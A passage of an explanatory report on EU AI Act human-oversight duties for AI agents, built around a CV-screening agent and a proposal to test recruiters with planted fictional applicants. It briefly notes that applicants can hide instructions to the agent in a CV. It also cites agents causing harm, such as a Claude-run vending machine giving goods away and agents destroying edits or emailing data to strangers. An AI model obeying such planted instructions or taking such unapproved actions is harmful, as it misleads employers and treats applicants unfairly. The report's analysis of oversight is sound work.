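The list gives overseers knowledge and power, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, but it does much less about attention. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, while Article 26 doesn't mention it, although deployers decide how many cases an overseer must handle in an hour. Awareness may also achieve little, since most people in Li and colleagues' experiment remained unsuspecting despite reminders.

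### When do the duties begin, and who will explain them?

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late.

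A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption could matter a great deal for agents, because vendors often replace the underlying model without renaming the product. If a new model counts as a significant change, most agents will lose the exemption quickly. Otherwise, an employer could use an old product with a new model for years without these protections.

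According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), employers have had to ensure since February 2025 that employees who use AI systems understand how the systems work and what risks they carry. This duty is much less specific than Article 14.

Companies have little guidance so far on how to comply with Article 14. European standards bodies are writing detailed standards, and providers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. In May 2026, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) listed three that were open for public comment, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, but none specifically on human oversight. The Commission plans separate guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a guideline devoted to Article 14.

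McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody explains how to meet the oversight duty or how anyone will enforce it. The complaint about enforcement is too strong, since Germany, for example, has made its Federal Network Agency the central supervisor. But the four articles don't give an inspector from that agency a way to decide whether a particular recruiter's oversight was effective.

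### Why do many agents fall outside the high-risk rules?

The Act classifies a system mainly by its provider's intended use rather than by how much damage it could do. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and it does not include writing software or answering suppliers' questions. The duties above therefore do not apply to an agent whose provider intends it only for such work, even if it could destroy an afternoon's edits or email a price list to a stranger. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

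The law firm Osborne Clarke's (2026) copy of the Act, marked up with the latest changes, shows that people who run an agent at home for purely personal reasons have no duties as deployers either.

The European Commission's draft would cover more general-purpose agents than this suggests. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding CV sorting in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent doing it. Read literally, the draft could cover many of the office agents now on sale, and vendors would have to either meet the high-risk requirements or clearly limit their products' uses in everything they publish.

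The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission had scheduled the final version for the end of 2026. Legal 500 still described the document as a draft on 12 November.

An employer can also bring an agent under the rules by putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. Data Protection Report gives the example of building an agent to sift CVs. The employer then takes on the provider's duties and would have to document the system, assess whether it meets the requirements, register it in an EU database, and state its accuracy and limits. Stating these could be difficult when the agent is built on another company's model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between model makers, the developers who build systems on those models, and the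 people who use them.

### What must a recruiter see before she confirms a rejection?

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. An agent reads their CVs, recommends rejecting 320 and asks a recruiter to confirm before it sends the rejection emails. This agent would normally be high-risk because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, Annex III covers recruitment systems that filter applications, including by screening CVs.

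The recruiter's confirmation doesn't change that. Under the Commission's draft, human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, and a provider cannot escape the rules just by requiring a person to take part. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* adds that a system whose output heavily influences which candidates advance may be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the final decision.

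The Act exempts some narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, perhaps including converting every CV to the same layout, unless the system profiles people. The vendor also couldn't have one agent extract qualifications and another rank candidates, then claim that the first was exempt, because under the draft, whether linked agents are exempt depends on their combined purpose.

Article 13 determines much of what the recruiter could learn before she starts. The instructions must state how accurate the employer can expect the agent to be, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. For example, they might report that the agent wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants overall but 11% of those who have taken a career break. They should probably also warn that an applicant can hide instructions to the agent in a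 CV, as happened in one of Li and colleagues' tests.

However, the provider must give these instructions to the employer, which might leave them with its IT department. The recruiter's own claim to the information is based on Article 14, which concerns overseers, and on the employer's duty to assign someone with the necessary training.

Applied to her work, the five parts of Article 14 might require the following:

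| What Article 14 must enable | What the recruiter would need | What the text leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system's limits | Error rates, and the kinds of CV the agent tends to misread | How much detail she must receive |
| Awareness of automation bias | Examples of confident recommendations that turned out wrong | Whether a written warning is enough |
| Interpreting the output | The job requirement the agent thinks the applicant fails, beside the relevant part of the CV | Whether every rejection needs its own explanation |
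| Overriding the output | A way to keep an applicant in the running before the email goes out | How many rejections she may confirm with one click |
| Stopping the system | A way to halt the agent partway through the emails, with a list of those already sent | What a "safe state" is when some applicants have already received a rejection |

The recruiter needs to see the relevant part of the CV more than the agent's stated reasons, because she can use it to check the recommendation herself. She also needs to see some of the 80 applicants whom the agent let through. A rejection for a two-year career break looks reasonable until she finds that another applicant with the same break has advanced. She would miss this if the screen showed only rejections. The duty to let overseers monitor the system's operation is a good argument for showing her both groups, but the Act doesn't explicitly require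 it.

The biggest gap concerns time. The recruiter would need almost three hours to review 320 rejections at about 33 seconds each, the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the consequence-based request. The four articles don't forbid a "confirm all" button. The employer must give her the "necessary support", which could reasonably include enough time, but the Act doesn't define that term.

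Lawmakers were more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the data that produced the match and who verified it. For recruitment, Article 12 requires only that the system can record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation. An employer could log that the recruiter confirmed 320 rejections without storing what was on her screen, and argue that this was enough.

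The employer must tell applicants that it uses the system. It must also keep any of the system's logs that it controls for at least six months. An applicant who first suspects unfair treatment after eight months may find that the employer has deleted the logs, or that only the vendor ever had them.

### What does guidance written for agents add?

Singapore's official guidance on agents makes recommendations to organisations in general and isn't limited to a list of high-risk uses, so it is relevant to the developer's coding agent and the purchasing manager's email agent as well as to recruitment. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, describes the guidance as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents.

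Article 14 of the AI Act gives overseers the ability to intervene but doesn't specify when the system should stop and ask for approval. Under Singapore's framework, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, and should define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". For the purchasing manager, the obvious checkpoint is just before an email leaves the company. The framework presents these checkpoints as a way of making people "meaningfully accountable", but that will work only if the person at the checkpoint can tell a good action from a bad one.

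Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reports that the framework promotes responsible use through transparency and training for end users. For training, the AI Act focuses on the people an employer assigns to oversight. End users and overseers of agents are often the same people, because whoever gives an agent a task usually approves its actions too. An employer that trained only a separate oversight team would miss most of the people who approve agents' actions.

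The United States is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for agents, which Digital Policy Alert lists as under deliberation. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, a related request for information, with comments due by 9 March, covered how people should supervise agents, when agents should refer matters to them, and how companies should log actions so that others can trace them. The request contained questions rather than recommendations, so it gives companies no guidance yet on what to put in an approval request or a log.

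### Does requiring an overseer make the oversight work?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Worse, having an overseer can make a faulty system seem acceptable and let the vendor and the agency avoid blame. In the recruitment case, the employer could point to a recruiter who confirmed every rejection, even if she never had time to read a CV.

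McClune gives an example of such a role drifting far from its purpose, in which contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI reportedly lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. A recruiter with 320 rejections to confirm could likewise use AI, by asking a chatbot whether the agent's reasons seem sound, and the record would still show a human decision.

Gardhouse and colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that the Act suits systems whose behaviour stays fairly stable once a company starts using them, and agents are less predictable. They give the example of an office vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run, which lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. An accuracy figure from Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide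 to how it performed at the Journal. A recruiter who relies on the error rates in the instructions faces the same problem if the provider measured them on applicants for very different jobs. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that companies buy so that nobody has to watch them.

Testing could answer part of this criticism. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and an employer can measure whether they do. Green himself proposes that agencies show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. The employer could add 40 fictional applicants who clearly meet the requirements to the agent's list of rejections over several months, and count how many the recruiter reinstates. If she reinstates 12, her detection rate is 30%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 18%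 to 45%. The employer should also count how often she reinstates unqualified applicants, because a recruiter who overrode every rejection would have a detection rate of 100%.

Such a result would be far more informative than a log of her clicks. If 50 of 1,000 real rejections were wrong, a recruiter with a 30% detection rate would correct 15 and leave 35 in place. The employer could then try smaller batches, or show the relevant part of the CV beside each recommendation, and see whether the rate improved. The test would probably overstate her detection rate somewhat, because a fictional applicant who clearly qualifies is easier to spot than a real one with unusual experience. Recruiters may also disagree about who deserves an interview, so the test works best for requirements that anyone can check, such as a licence or a language.

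The Act sets no minimum detection rate, and none of the four articles expressly requires such a test. A provider could still introduce one, because it can specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions called for planted cases every quarter, the deployer would have to run them.

A low score would not show whether the provider or the employer was at fault. The provider might have designed a screen that hides important information, or the employer might have given the recruiter half an hour for 320 cases. Repeating the test with the same screen and more time would help a regulator tell which.
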